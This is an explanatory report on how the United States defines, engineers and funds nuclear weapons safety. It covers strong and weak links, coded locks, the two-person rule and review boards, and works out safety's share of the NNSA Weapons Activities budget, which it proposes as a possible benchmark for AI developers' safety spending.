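# Safety spending as a share of nuclear weapons budgets, and its use as a benchmark for AI

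## What does safety mean in a nuclear arsenal, and who pays for it?

Nuclear weapons safety is the work of preventing a state's own weapons from exploding by accident. US officials include it in what they call surety, which also covers protecting the weapons from theft, sabotage and unauthorised use. The state that builds the weapons also pays the engineers, guards and inspectors who do this work.

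The share of a nuclear weapons budget spent on safety might serve as a yardstick for companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), which must also decide how much to spend on keeping a powerful technology under control. In the US budget, that share ranges from about 0.2 percent to about a quarter of the same account, depending on which kinds of work count as safety, so the definitions have to come first.

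### The always/never problem

A nuclear weapon must always detonate when the president orders it to and never otherwise. Insiders call this the always/never rule, according to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's public handbook on nuclear weapons. The two requirements conflict because any feature added to prevent an accident can also break and leave the weapon a dud, as Weaver, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, explains in the paper *One in a Million, Given the Accident*. When engineers at Sandia, one of the three US weapons laboratories, pressed in the late 1950s for missile warheads to carry a switch that would close only under the conditions of flight, the Army objected that another switch would hurt reliability.

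Four separate aims come out of this conflict.

- **Safety** concerns accidents, such as a crash, a fire, a lightning strike or a technician's mistake. The main aim is to prevent a nuclear detonation, and a lesser one is to keep plutonium from scattering.
- **Security** concerns people who want to steal, damage or tamper with a weapon. Guards, fences and the screening of staff all serve it.
- **Use control** lets authorised people use a weapon in time, and blocks or delays everyone else. A guard keeps a thief away from a bomb, while use control is there for the thief who has already reached it, or for a crew member acting without orders. The best-known device is the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock that prevents arming until someone enters the right code.
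- **Reliability** is the probability that a weapon will work as designed when properly ordered.

Making a nuclear weapon more reliable does not necessarily make it safer, though in most machines, such as cars, the two go together. Suppose a bomb's firing circuit runs on a battery that has gone flat with age, so the bomb will fail when the president orders its use. Replacing the battery restores the "always" half of the rule but does nothing for the "never" half; if anything, the bomb was safer with the flat battery. The US budget includes spending of this sort on what officials call limited-life components, parts that wear out before the weapon does. The Department of Defense handbook makes a similar distinction between reliability, which depends on what must work, and safety, which depends on how things fail. A weapon has to stay safe even in a wreck, where nobody expects it to function.

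Security is harder to classify. A stolen bomb threatens the "never" half, but a saboteur might instead want to stop a weapon from working. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), the order that governs surety in the warhead programme, covers both dangers. Safety and security can also conflict, so the order requires the groups that study explosive safety to check whether security operations and use-control measures create new accident risks.

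Officials also disagree on what "surety" covers. The Department of Energy uses it to mean safety, security and use control. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) also requires that there be no "degradation of weapon effectiveness", which includes part of reliability. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons and Systems Surety* (2026) keeps that clause and adds one on the release of hazardous radioactive material. The difference matters for the budget because, under the military definition, someone could argue that the new battery is surety spending.

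The Department of Defense defines safety as protection within the limits of "operational effectiveness, time, and cost". It also defines "prevent" as making an event as unlikely as possible, which does not guarantee that the event will never happen. Officials have therefore never treated safety as something to pursue regardless of cost.

### How unlikely must an accidental detonation be?

The US government publishes numbers for one part of safety, the design of the warhead. The Department of Energy reissued them in August 2026, and they match the three in the Defense Department's handbook.

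| Situation | Event to prevent | Highest allowable probability |
|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions, before the weapon receives the signals that enable it to fire | Nuclear detonation | 1 in a billion per weapon, over its lifetime |
| Abnormal conditions, before the weapon receives those signals | Nuclear detonation | 1 in a million per credible accident or exposure |
| The high explosive goes off from a single point | Nuclear yield above 4 pounds of TNT | 1 in a million per event |

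Normal conditions are those that a weapon should survive in working order. They include the acceleration of a missile launch and, in one example from the Department of Defense handbook, the shock of a container dropping two inches. The limit applies to one weapon over its whole life. If each weapon in an arsenal of 5,000 only just met the limit, the chance that any of them would ever go off in normal conditions would be about 1 in 200,000.

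The limit for abnormal conditions works differently, because it assumes that something has already gone wrong: an aircraft has crashed, a ship is on fire, a bullet has hit the weapon. It puts no cap on how often such things happen. For an arsenal of N weapons that suffers A accidents, each involving one weapon, the chance of an accidental detonation is at most roughly

N × (1 in a billion) + A × (1 in a million).

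For an arsenal of 5,000 weapons that has 30 accidents, the total risk is 35 in a million, or about 1 in 29,000, and the accidents account for 30 of those 35 parts. Thirty is a reasonable number, since Weaver counts more than 30 US accidents and incidents from 1951 to 1960, although many of those weapons travelled with their nuclear material removed. A state can therefore lower the risk by paying for a better warhead or by paying to have fewer accidents, and a count of safety spending that includes only the warhead leaves out spending on accident prevention.

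The first stage of a warhead has a core of fissile material, called the pit, surrounded by conventional high explosive. The explosive must squeeze the pit evenly to cause a nuclear explosion. In a crash or fire, it would more likely start to detonate at one spot and squeeze the pit unevenly. The one-point rule requires that, even then, the nuclear energy released almost certainly stay below that of 4 pounds (1.8 kilograms) of TNT. The Department of Energy also requires the warhead to meet this limit through its basic design, without relying on added safety devices.

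A weapon that passes can still release radioactive material in an accident. When a bomber crashed near Palomares in Spain in 1966, the high explosive in two of its bombs went off and scattered radioactive material, but there was no nuclear explosion. The order sets no probability limit for this kind of accident. It requires designers to include features that reduce the dispersal of fissile material, but does not specify by how much. Use control has numerical requirements for how long a device must delay an intruder, but these are classified.

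The numbers date from 1968, when Carl Walske, the Defense Secretary's assistant for atomic energy, set them to clear up confusion. Weaver recounts that agencies had been quoting probabilities without making clear whether they covered one weapon or all of them, or a year or a lifetime. Some included the chance of the accident itself, while others assumed the accident had happened. One early military study assumed that the public would tolerate nuclear accidents about as often as major natural disasters, and proposed limits of 1 in 100,000 a year for hydrogen bombs and 1 in 125 a year for atomic bombs.

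Walske's wording settled what the numbers mean, but not whether a given weapon meets them, which would take too many crashes to test directly. Sandia's safety engineers concluded soon afterwards that too few weapons had been in accidents to provide useful statistics, so they argued from the design instead. If two barriers each fail once in a thousand accidents, and fail independently, both will fail together once in a million. The argument depends on that independence, which Weaver concedes becomes harder to secure as a design grows more complex. "One in a million" is therefore best read as a design target that engineers support with tests, computer models and reasoning, rather than as an observed accident rate.

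### Two departments, two budgets

Two departments pay for the US nuclear arsenal. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency inside the Department of Energy, pays for the warheads. It designs, builds and dismantles them, develops their safety and use-control features, guards its own laboratories and plants, and transports the weapons to and from the military. The Defense Department (called the Department of War in documents from 2026) pays for the missiles, aircraft and submarines that deliver the warheads. It also pays for guarding weapons in the field, where they are kept for most of their service lives, and for most of nuclear command and control, which consists of the people, sensors and communications that leaders use to detect an attack and to order or withhold a nuclear strike.

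The split follows custody and expertise rather than the four aims. For a bomb at an air base, NNSA has paid for the lock inside it and the Defense Department pays for the guards around it, so use control and security come out of different budgets. Each department also has its own duty to judge whether the weapon is safe, under an agreement that the two secretaries signed in 1983.

Most of the money is on the military side. The Congressional Budget Office, in *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2025 to 2034* (2025), put the cost of both departments' plans at $946 billion over ten years, or about $95 billion a year. Breaking Defense, a trade publication, lists the parts:

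- $357 billion to operate and sustain the forces
- $309 billion to modernise delivery systems and the weapons they carry
- $72 billion for laboratory and production facilities
- $79 billion to modernise command, control, communications and early warning
- $129 billion for likely cost overruns.

Safety work is spread across several of these parts, and none of them is a safety budget. The most recent breakdown by department found for this report is older, from the budget office's 2021 estimate. The Arms Control Association's *Projected Cost of U.S. Nuclear Arsenal Rises* gives the ten-year figures from that estimate as $229 billion for the Energy Department and $406 billion for the Defense Department, so Energy's share was a little over a third.

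It is hard to decide how much command and control spending counts as safety. The Congressional Budget Office's earlier analysis, which covered the 2014 budget, described these systems as necessary to operate nuclear forces "safely and effectively". The same network stops unauthorised launches and carries the orders for authorised ones, so its spending cannot be divided between the two functions.

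The safety share depends as much on the choice of total as on what counts as safety. A billion dollars of safety work would be 3.6 percent of the $27.4 billion that NNSA has requested for its weapons account for 2027, but about 1 percent of the $95 billion a year for both departments. The NNSA account is easier to work with because its published figures are more detailed, but a share based on it leaves out the guards at the air base and the whole military side of command and control.

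### Reading the budget

The US government's **fiscal year** runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named for the calendar year in which it ends, so fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026. A **request** is the amount the president asks Congress to provide. An **enacted** amount is what Congress has voted into law, which can be higher or lower.

The National Nuclear Security Administration's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* lists $19.3 billion enacted for 2025, $20.4 billion enacted for 2026 and $27.4 billion requested for 2027 for Weapons Activities, the agency's main weapons account. The 2027 request is 35 percent above the enacted figure for 2026, but that figure excludes $3.9 billion that the agency received under a separate law, the Working Families Tax Cut Act. The agency expects to commit most of this money during fiscal 2026, and adding the whole sum to that year reduces the increase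 to about 13 percent. Any estimate of safety's share of the 2026 budget also depends on whether the extra money is counted.

An enacted budget amount is only permission to spend. The National Nuclear Security Administration asks Congress to keep nearly all of its weapons funding available until it is spent, so some of the money enacted for one year will pay for work in later years.

A safety share should count only spending inside the weapons programme. Missile defence and civil defence protect the public from other countries' nuclear weapons, but they don't stop a US warhead from going off in a fire. Arms control is harder to exclude, because a smaller arsenal should have fewer accidents. But its budget pays for treaties and verification, and the reduction in accidents is a by-product. Excluding arms control also excludes NNSA's separate nonproliferation account, for which the agency has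 requested $2.4 billion in 2027.

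## How do the safety devices, locks and reviews work, and what did they cost?

The remaining spending inside the weapons programme pays for warhead parts, coded locks, rules for the people who handle weapons, and reviews by engineers and officers. The costs of these measures differ considerably, because some require a new warhead design and others a second person on duty day and night. A lock may be cheap to install, but it can make a weapon unusable until somebody sends the code.

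### Keeping stray electricity away from the detonators

A warhead fires when a unit called the firing set sends a strong electrical pulse to the detonators, which set off the high explosive around the pit. An accident can also supply electricity, for example if lightning strikes or if burning insulation lets a battery connect to the wrong wire. Early designers tended to assume that a fire would break the circuits and leave a dud. Engineers later found that some short circuits could cause further faults and make the weapon more dangerous.

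Since the 1970s, US designers have used an approach called enhanced nuclear detonation safety. They enclose the firing set and detonators in a barrier that keeps out electricity from any unintended source. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories call this isolation. Under a second principle, incompatibility, the protected parts should respond only to energy or information that an accident will not duplicate by chance. A third principle, inoperability, covers accidents bad enough to damage the barrier. Some part that the weapon needs to fire must fail before the barrier does.

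A barrier with no opening would prevent intended detonations as well as accidental ones, so designers leave a gap and put a switch in it, called a strong link. The strong link keeps the circuit broken until it receives a particular pattern of pulses. For example, if the pattern had 20 steps with two possible values each, a random sequence would match it about once in a million tries. Designs can use two strong links with different patterns, one corresponding to a person's deliberate decision to use the weapon and the other to the conditions of a real flight.

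The weak link is a part the firing set needs to work, such as a capacitor, which stores electrical charge. Designers choose a part that fails early and permanently when heated.

Suppose a truck carrying a warhead catches fire. In this example, with illustrative numbers, both links start at 20°C and warm by 10°C a minute. The weak link fails at 150°C, and the strong link stays dependable up to 600°C.

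1. **At the start**, both links are in working order. Current from a damaged battery reaches the barrier and stops at the strong link.
2. **After 13 minutes**, the weak link reaches 150°C and fails. The warhead can no longer fire, even on a proper order.
3. **For the next 45 minutes**, the strong link still blocks the current, and the firing set could not use it anyway.
4. **After 58 minutes**, the strong link reaches 600°C. It may warp or melt, and nobody can be sure that it still blocks anything. Any current that gets past it now meets a dead firing set.

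The design has to keep the strong link from failing first, because current could then get in while the firing set still worked.

Fires heat unevenly, so a jet of burning fuel might hit the strong link directly while the weak link stays cooler. With the temperatures above, the weak link fails after 130 degrees of warming and the strong link after 580, so the weak link still fails first as long as the strong link heats less than about 4.5 times as fast. Designers therefore try to place the two links close together, so that one fire heats both.

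The safety claim is then that protection would be lost only if two unlikely failures coincided. The strong link would have to let current through, and the weak link would have to still work when it should have stopped working. The one-in-a-million argument applies to such a pair only if the failures are independent.

A shared cause can undo the argument. Write *s* for the chance that the strong link fails, *w* for the chance that the weak link wrongly survives, and *c* for the share of strong-link failures whose cause also keeps the weak link alive. A faulty assumption about how heat moves through the warhead could be one such cause. The chance of both failures is then

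*s* × [*c* + (1 − *c*) × *w*].

With *s* and *w* at one in a thousand and *c* at zero, the result is one in a million. If *c* is 1 percent, it becomes about 1 in 91,000, which is 11 times the official limit for abnormal conditions. Even a *c* of one in a thousand roughly doubles the risk. Once a shared cause accounts for most of the risk, improving each link helps little, so engineers put much of their effort into finding shared causes. For this reason, Sandia recommends "independent failure causes among layers" in its design guidance.

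The approach saves money on testing. Weaver writes that passive features, which need no power or command to work, let engineers claim safety levels such as one in a million with no underground nuclear tests and only limited non-nuclear ones. The claim depends on correctly predicting how materials behave in an accident, so some testing continues. The Department of Energy's *Weapons Activities FY 2027 Congressional Justification* includes tests of how the W80-1, a cruise missile warhead, responds to abnormal heat, and an analysis of what static electricity could do to the B83 bomb.

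The same budget request includes a project to develop a replacement for the strong link, called Megasonics Information Based Safety, which the department describes as "faster and cheaper" than designs based on strong links. The wording suggests that officials want an alternative because strong links are slow and expensive to make. A replacement would still have to keep out stray energy and fail independently of the other layers, and proving that it does could use up some of the savings.

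### Explosive that survives a crash and a pit that survives a fire

Strong and weak links control electricity, so they can't stop a crash or fire from setting off the high explosive directly, which happened at Palomares.

Insensitive high explosive is much less likely than conventional high explosive to detonate in a fire, fall or impact. The US type uses the compound TATB. It can burn, but burning doesn't crush the pit or scatter plutonium over a wide area as a detonation would. It therefore reduces the risk of a detonation that scatters plutonium, a kind of accident for which the official rules set no probability limit.

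Insensitive explosive holds less energy per kilogram than the ordinary kind. If it gave two-thirds as much energy (again an illustrative figure), a 30-kilogram charge would have to grow to 45 kilograms. The extra weight matters little in a large bomb, but on a missile it can mean a shorter range or fewer warheads, and the armed services and laboratories have argued over that trade-off. Insensitive explosive is also harder to set off on purpose, so designers need a stronger means of starting it.

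A fire can also spread plutonium without any detonation. Plutonium melts at about 640°C, and burning aviation fuel can get hotter than that. A fire-resistant pit has a shell made of a metal with a higher melting point, meant to contain the molten plutonium. The shell can't survive if the explosive around it detonates, so a fire-resistant pit gives the most protection in a warhead that also has insensitive explosive.

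Both features are hard to add to a finished warhead because they change its first stage, and engineers must then show that the altered design still works. They are usually introduced with a new or heavily refurbished warhead, and their cost is part of that warhead's budget. For example, insensitive explosive in the first stage is a key design requirement for the W80-4, a refurbished cruise missile warhead. The Department of Energy has requested $1.05 billion for the W80-4 programme in 2027, but that money also pays to deal with ageing parts and to fit the warhead to a new missile, so the total does not show how much the safer explosive costs. This report calls such spending an embedded safety cost.

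Some of the cost continues while the explosive is in use. One of the department's projects for 2027 is to find a new binder, the plastic that holds the explosive grains together, for an insensitive explosive called PBX 9502. Supplies of the current binder are uncertain because it depends on PFAS, a group of long-lasting fluorine chemicals. The laboratories are also looking for new insensitive molecules that perform better and are easier to make. If they succeed, the weight penalty should shrink.

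### The first coded locks

A strong link responds to the right signal no matter who sends it, so a separate lock, the permissive action link (PAL), is meant to stop unauthorised people. The United States first ordered PALs in large numbers because of worries about its allies.

By the early 1960s, the United States had placed nuclear weapons with allied forces in the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO). US custodians were in charge of the weapons, but allied crews would deliver them in a war. According to the National Security Archive, a research centre that publishes declassified documents, President Kennedy wondered whether US control of these weapons "actually conformed to law". The Italian government wanted some control over the use of any nuclear weapon on its territory. American officials worried that an ally might seize a weapon or that someone mentally ill might try to fire one.

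An official named Pender was also troubled by the impression that US units in the field would use their weapons "when and how they see fit" in a conflict, without waiting for the president, according to an archive briefing reposted by OpEdNews.

The Federation of American Scientists' *NSAM List*, an index of Kennedy's national security orders, has an entry from April 1961 on protecting nuclear weapons in NATO Europe against unauthorised use. That August, during the Berlin crisis, Kennedy asked the Defense Secretary to have a task force on command and control look urgently at stronger measures. He and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, also stopped sending weapons to the European allies until plans for the locks were under way, so the forces meant to use those weapons had to wait for them.

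Kennedy gave the main order on 6 June 1962, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). He attached a review by Jerome Wiesner, his science adviser, who had listed four things that a lock might be for, in order of technical difficulty:

- stopping a single mentally ill person
- meeting the legal and political requirements for US control
- preventing unauthorised use by American or allied forces during high tension or combat
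- making a weapon unusable to an organised group or foreign power that had seized it.

Wiesner thought existing precautions partly met the first aim. He thought the available locks would add "probably decisive" protection against a lone individual and would deter troops from acting without orders, but would need further development to fully meet the last aim. He left the legal question out of his review.

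The planned locks were fairly simple. Aircraft bombs and longer-range missile warheads would get an electromechanical lock that needed a preset number to open. Bombs that could not easily be fitted with one would get mechanical combination locks as a stopgap. The plan had no specific device for the Davy Crockett, a very small battlefield weapon.

The Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the warhead programme, estimated the cost of five versions. The table gives the estimates that accompanied the White House order.

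| Option | Weapons that would get locks | Expected completion | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy, and bombs for allied aircraft on quick-reaction alert | June 1963 | $2.9 million |
| II | All weapons assigned to allied forces, except those for British delivery systems based in Britain | October 1963 | $8.1 million |
| III | All weapons assigned to allied forces | December 1963 | $10.2 million |
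| IV | Option III plus weapons for US forces committed to NATO, except those on US delivery systems in Britain | March 1964 | $15.2 million |
| V | Option IV plus US weapons in Britain and on carriers in European waters | August 1964 | $23.4 million |

Kennedy chose option V. Although the original concern was allied control, $13.2 million, or 56 percent of the planned spending, was for locks on US forces' weapons. Locking every weapon assigned to allied forces would have cost the other $10.2 million.

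Consumer prices have risen between tenfold and elevenfold since 1962, so $23.4 million is roughly $250 million in today's money. That is about 0.9 percent of the $27.4 billion requested for the US weapons account in 2027. The comparison gives only a sense of scale, because the work was to take about two years and the 1963 weapons budget differed from today's by more than inflation.

The figure is a forecast from before the work began, though people often quote it as what the locks cost. It leaves out the urgent research on more advanced locks that Kennedy ordered at the same time, which Wiesner understood the commission already had money for. The released text gives no figure for distributing the codes that opened the locks. It also omits the number of weapons that were to get locks, so it can't be used to calculate a price per lock.

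Wiesner called the cost "relatively small" and advised Kennedy to decide on policy grounds alone. He saw little risk that such simple devices would make the weapons less reliable. Readiness was a harder problem, because a locked weapon would not work if the number that unlocked it failed to arrive from headquarters. Commanders at any level could hold the numbers. Keeping them at a high level gave tighter control but made the weapon more dependent on communications. In an emergency, officials could release the number to the US custodian in the field, which would restore the earlier readiness but give up the added control.

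Money was evidently not enough to finish the job quickly. The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the programme top priority in March, nine months after the order. The order covered only Europe. In the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963), written that August, officials put off a decision on locks for the Minuteman, a long-range missile based in the United States, until they had seen a feasibility report.

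### Managing the codes

The locks depend on people to generate the codes, keep them secret, load them into the right weapons, change them and get them to the right people in time. The Energy Department does its part of this work with equipment and software called the Code Management System. It plans to develop and deploy a new version that meets the requirements of the National Security Agency, which sets US standards for protecting secret communications.

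The department pays for the new code system from a budget line for work shared by several types of weapon. It has requested $741 million for that line in 2027, $108 million more than Congress enacted for 2026. It attributes the increase to the new code system, other surety equipment, more weapon inspection and better digital engineering, but does not give a separate figure for each.

The locks are also due for a change. A large enough quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to solve certain problems quickly, could break some of today's encryption. Federal standards therefore require that by 2033 all US nuclear weapons have coded control that can resist such a machine. The department plans to develop the technology and install it when opportunities arise.

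Finding those opportunities may be the hard part. The department does not expect the first W87-1, a new warhead for land-based missiles, until 2033, or the first W93, for submarines, until 2035. New production alone can't meet the deadline, so many weapons already in service will probably need an upgrade. Opening a warhead takes scarce plant time and carries risks. Changing the coded control during maintenance that is already planned would be cheaper, but the cost would then be hard to identify in the budget.

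The department is making other additions to existing weapons under the name Integrated Surety Architecture, which includes equipment for shipping them. It plans to restart this work on the W80-1 in 2027. It has requested $16.9 million more for the W80 line than in 2026, and attributes the increase to the restart and to preparations for the W80-4, so this figure, too, covers more than the safety upgrade.

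### Two people, and the right people

Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or with certain critical parts and codes. Two authorised people must be present, and each must know enough about the task to notice if the other does something wrong. The rule guards against mistakes as well as sabotage, so it serves both safety and use control.

The cost of requiring a second person at a post is mostly wages. Keeping one person there at all hours takes 8,760 hours of work a year, or about 4.9 people working 1,800 hours each, and keeping a second person there takes as many again. At an assumed $150,000 a year each in pay, benefits and training, those extra staff cost roughly $730,000 a year. At that rate, $250 million, the cost of the first PAL programme in today's money, would pay for a second person at 34 such posts for ten years. The extra cost is lower for jobs that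 need two people anyway, including much of the work on heavy warheads.

The two-person rule can fail if both people are wrong or plan something together. It helps most when their failures are independent, as with the links in the warhead. If one person in a thousand would misuse a weapon, only one randomly chosen pair in a million would consist of two people willing to do so. But real pairs are not random. They may be friends, or the junior one may do whatever the senior one says. Training and rotating partners can reduce these shared influences, though no one can test a pair of people the way engineers test a capacitor.

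Personnel screening is meant to lower the one-in-a-thousand figure. Both departments check people before they work with nuclear weapons and keep monitoring them afterwards. Reviewers consider factors such as medical and mental health, drug and alcohol use, money troubles and conduct at work. A supervisor can take someone off these duties over even a temporary concern, such as a medicine that causes drowsiness.

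Screening means paying for investigators, doctors and record-keepers, and for the time of the people they examine. It also reduces the number of people available. A unit that needs 100 qualified people on an average day, and has 5 percent of its staff off nuclear duties at any time, must keep about 105. The five extra salaries are likely to appear in the budget as ordinary military or contractor pay rather than as a safety cost.

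### Boards that review the weapon

Someone also has to check that the devices and rules work together. In a memorandum of 13 November 1963 to the Defense Secretary and the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, Kennedy approved a procedure for setting safety rules for nuclear weapons and the systems that carry them (Kennedy, 1963). He also asked for a summary of the general rules and of the procedures for the new locks.

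Two kinds of group now do much of this work. Nuclear Explosive Safety Study Groups examine the work that Energy Department workers do on a weapon, such as taking it apart at a plant. Nuclear Weapon System Surety Groups examine the weapon in military hands, along with its aircraft or missile and its crew's procedures. The groups have to study the operation as well as the warhead, because a warhead that passes every laboratory test can still become dangerous because of a badly designed hoist or a confusing checklist.

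The safety reviews depend on engineers' estimates of how a weapon would react to a mishap, such as a technician dropping a tool or carrying a static charge. The Energy Department calls this reaction "weapon response" and plans to update its analysis for the W78, an older missile warhead, in 2027. The department also pays for safety studies of retired weapons that the military is holding until they are dismantled. These weapons no longer add to deterrence, but the government must still pay to keep them safe until then.

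Reviewers are less useful if they answer to the people whose work they review. A project manager who is late and over budget has reason to accept a weak safety case. Sandia's guidance therefore calls for independent assessments throughout a weapon's life, from design and production to dismantlement, by assessors with their own funding and management chain. Some duplicated work is unavoidable under this arrangement. Nor does it guarantee independent judgement, since assessors may still rely on the same test data and computer models as the designers.

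The cost of reviews is hard to separate from the cost of ordinary upkeep. When inspectors find a defect in a warhead, engineers look for its cause, work out how many other weapons have it, and judge whether it affects safety or performance. The same investigation covers both, so any split of its cost between safety and reliability would be an accounting convention.

### Hardware, staff time and readiness

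Most of these measures have more than one kind of cost, and the largest does not always appear in a budget.

| Measure | Hardware | Staff time | Readiness or performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and weak links | **Main cost:** parts in each warhead | Testing and the search for shared causes of failure | More parts that must work when needed |
| Insensitive explosive | **Main cost:** a new charge and often a new first stage | Proving the new design | Extra weight, which can reduce range or payload |
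| Fire-resistant pit | **Main cost:** a different pit | Proving the new design | Possible extra weight |
| PALs and code management | Locks and code equipment | Protecting, changing and distributing codes | **Main cost:** the weapon will not work until the code arrives |
| Two-person rule | Little | **Main cost:** a second qualified person | Work stops if one person is missing |
| Personnel screening | Little | **Main cost:** investigations, medical checks and supervision | Fewer people available for duty |
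| Safety reviews | Little | **Main cost:** reviewers and the engineers who support them | Operations may have to wait for approval |

The choice of main cost in each row is a judgement. The choice for PALs is the most open to dispute, because a modern code system needs a good deal of equipment and staff, and a state with very reliable communications may lose little readiness by locking its weapons.

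Engineers recognised the readiness problem before Kennedy's order. Sandia Corporation's *Nuclear Weapon Safety* (1961) examined how safety was affected as the armed services spread weapons widely and kept them at maximum readiness. Sandia wrote it with the two warhead design laboratories and looked for improvements that would keep a "satisfactory balance" between peacetime safety and operational use.

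A government can estimate the cost of lost readiness by working out what it would have to buy to make up the loss. Suppose commanders want 100 usable weapons and the unlock code reaches each weapon 98 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, 102 locked weapons will provide about 100 usable ones on average, so the lost readiness costs as much as two extra weapons. If the failures come from a single broken communications link, all 102 weapons may stay locked at once, and buying more of them won't help. The government would need a second link, which the Defense Department would probably pay for, even though the Energy Department paid for the lock that made it necessary.

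## What share of the United States nuclear weapons budget goes to safety?

The lowest estimate of the share, about 0.2 percent of the account that pays for US warheads, is a **narrow count**, which includes only budget lines whose stated purpose is surety, of which there is one. A **broad count** adds lines that contribute to safety but also serve other purposes. In the 2026 budget, a broad count that extends only through guards and secure transport comes to 10 percent. Adding stockpile upkeep and assessment raises it to about 27 percent.

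### Adding up the lines

The Department of Energy's budget request for fiscal 2027 lists the amounts Congress enacted for 2025 and 2026 and the amounts the department requested for 2027, which allows the same calculation for all three years. The table starts with the budget item closest to the everyday meaning of weapon safety. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Budget line | 2025 enacted | 2026 enacted | 2027 request |
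|---|---|---|---|
| Surety Technology | 35.9 | 32.3 | 63.4 |
| Nuclear Enterprise Assurance (protection from hidden tampering) | 75.0 | 117.2 | 121.0 |
| Safety and Environmental Operations (mostly plant safety) | 155.0 | 194.4 | 217.9 |
| Secure Transportation Asset | 354.2 | 448.8 | 587.1 |
| Defense Nuclear Security (guards and site protection) | 1,084.1 | 1,245.4 | 1,305.8 |
| Stockpile Operations (upkeep and inspection) | 1,376.3 | 1,720.2 | 1,885.3 |
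| Assessment Science | 935.7 | 975.8 | 1,504.3 |
| Advanced Simulation and Computing | 850.0 | 866.0 | 909.8 |
| **Whole Weapons Activities account** | **19,293.0** | **20,378.0** | **27,441.2** |

For 2026, the first five lines total $2,038.1 million (32.3 + 117.2 + 194.4 + 448.8 + 1,245.4), or 10.0 percent of the $20,378 million account. The last three lines add $3,562.0 million, which brings the total to $5,600.1 million, or 27.5 percent. The next table gives the running total after each line and its share of the account.

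| After adding | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surety Technology | 35.9 (0.19%) | 32.3 (0.16%) | 63.4 (0.23%) |
| Nuclear Enterprise Assurance | 110.9 (0.57%) | 149.5 (0.73%) | 184.4 (0.67%) |
| Safety and Environmental Operations | 265.9 (1.4%) | 343.9 (1.7%) | 402.3 (1.5%) |
| Secure Transportation Asset | 620.1 (3.2%) | 792.7 (3.9%) | 989.4 (3.6%) |
| Defense Nuclear Security | 1,704.2 (8.8%) | 2,038.1 (10.0%) | 2,295.2 (8.4%) |
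| Stockpile Operations | 3,080.4 (16.0%) | 3,758.3 (18.4%) | 4,180.5 (15.2%) |
| Assessment Science | 4,016.1 (20.8%) | 4,734.1 (23.2%) | 5,684.8 (20.7%) |
| Advanced Simulation and Computing | 4,866.1 (25.2%) | 5,600.1 (27.5%) | 6,594.5 (24.0%) |

The 10 percent figure depends mostly on guarding, which makes up 61 percent of the first five lines in 2026. Guarding and transport together make up 83 percent. Counting only half of the guarding budget as safety spending would lower the figure to 6.9 percent. Doing the same for Surety Technology would lower it by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

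### What the money buys, and what a critic would leave out

Surety Technology pays for the invention and early development of safety, security and use-control features. Other budget lines pay to build those features and put them into weapons, so the 0.2 percent is closer to a research budget than to a total for US spending on warhead safety. Even the Surety Technology line is arguably not purely safety spending, because the department gives it two aims, preventing unauthorised use and "maximizing the reliability of authorized use".

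The request would nearly double the surety line, from $32.3 million to $63.4 million. The department attributes the wider programme's growth mainly to shortages of materials and the need for new components, and gives no separate reason for the surety increase. It plans to keep the line between about $59 million and $66 million a year through 2031. That is 0.20 to 0.23 percent of the planned account, so the narrow share would hardly change.

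Nuclear Enterprise Assurance looks for sabotage by foreign states, for example through a supplier's parts or the software in a testing machine. The department fears that such sabotage could stop a weapon from working when the president orders its use, or cause unauthorised use. Only the second danger belongs to the "never" half of the always/never problem, but the same teams try to prevent both, and the budget does not separate the time they spend on each.

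Safety and Environmental Operations pays for research on nuclear safety, packaging for nuclear materials and environmental work at the sites. It also pays to prevent criticality accidents, in which too much fissile material comes together by mistake and starts a chain reaction. Such an accident can kill people nearby with a burst of radiation, but it is very different from a warhead detonating. This work has little to do with a weapon exploding by accident, and a critic would call it industrial safety, which any factory handling uranium or plutonium has to pay for.

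Secure Transportation Asset covers the federal agents, armoured trucks, escort vehicles and aircraft that move weapons, weapon parts and nuclear material between sites. The department is developing a new armoured trailer, the Mobile Guardian Transporter, and expects to finish the first production unit in 2029. Some of this spending is ordinary haulage, since plants would need deliveries even if there were no risk of attack. A fairer measure would count only the extra cost of moving the cargo safely and securely, but the budget has no figure for that.

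Spending on guards raises a similar problem. Defense Nuclear Security employs more than 2,200 protective force officers to guard more than 6,000 buildings and about 60,000 people. They protect finished weapons and plutonium, but also staff, equipment and secrets. The department attributes part of its growing need for security to new factories, including the two sites where it plans to make plutonium pits. The cost of guards can therefore rise because the country is making more weapons, without making any one of them safer.

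Stockpile Operations is harder to defend as safety spending. It pays to replace parts that wear out, such as the neutron generators that help start the nuclear reaction, mainly to keep the warheads working. But it also pays engineers to take weapons apart, test the pieces and investigate defects, some of which affect safety. Excluding the whole line would leave out much of the spending on routine inspection of the arsenal.

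The Assessment Science budget line funds experiments on plutonium, explosives and other warhead materials, including subcritical experiments, which use plutonium but stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. The results help the laboratories judge each year whether the stockpile is safe, secure and effective, and certify new warheads. In 2027, the department plans four campaigns of subcritical experiments to study the ageing of plutonium and the effects of changes in design and materials. Most of this research is about whether a weapon will work. The line also includes $261 million for construction in 2027, and leaving that out lowers the broadest share from 24.0 to 23.1 percent.

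The supercomputers and software funded by Advanced Simulation and Computing support the same yearly judgement. Some of the program's money also helps intelligence agencies assess other countries' nuclear weapons. Engineers can use simulations to study accidents and intended explosions, but the published budget does not give the share of computing time used for each.

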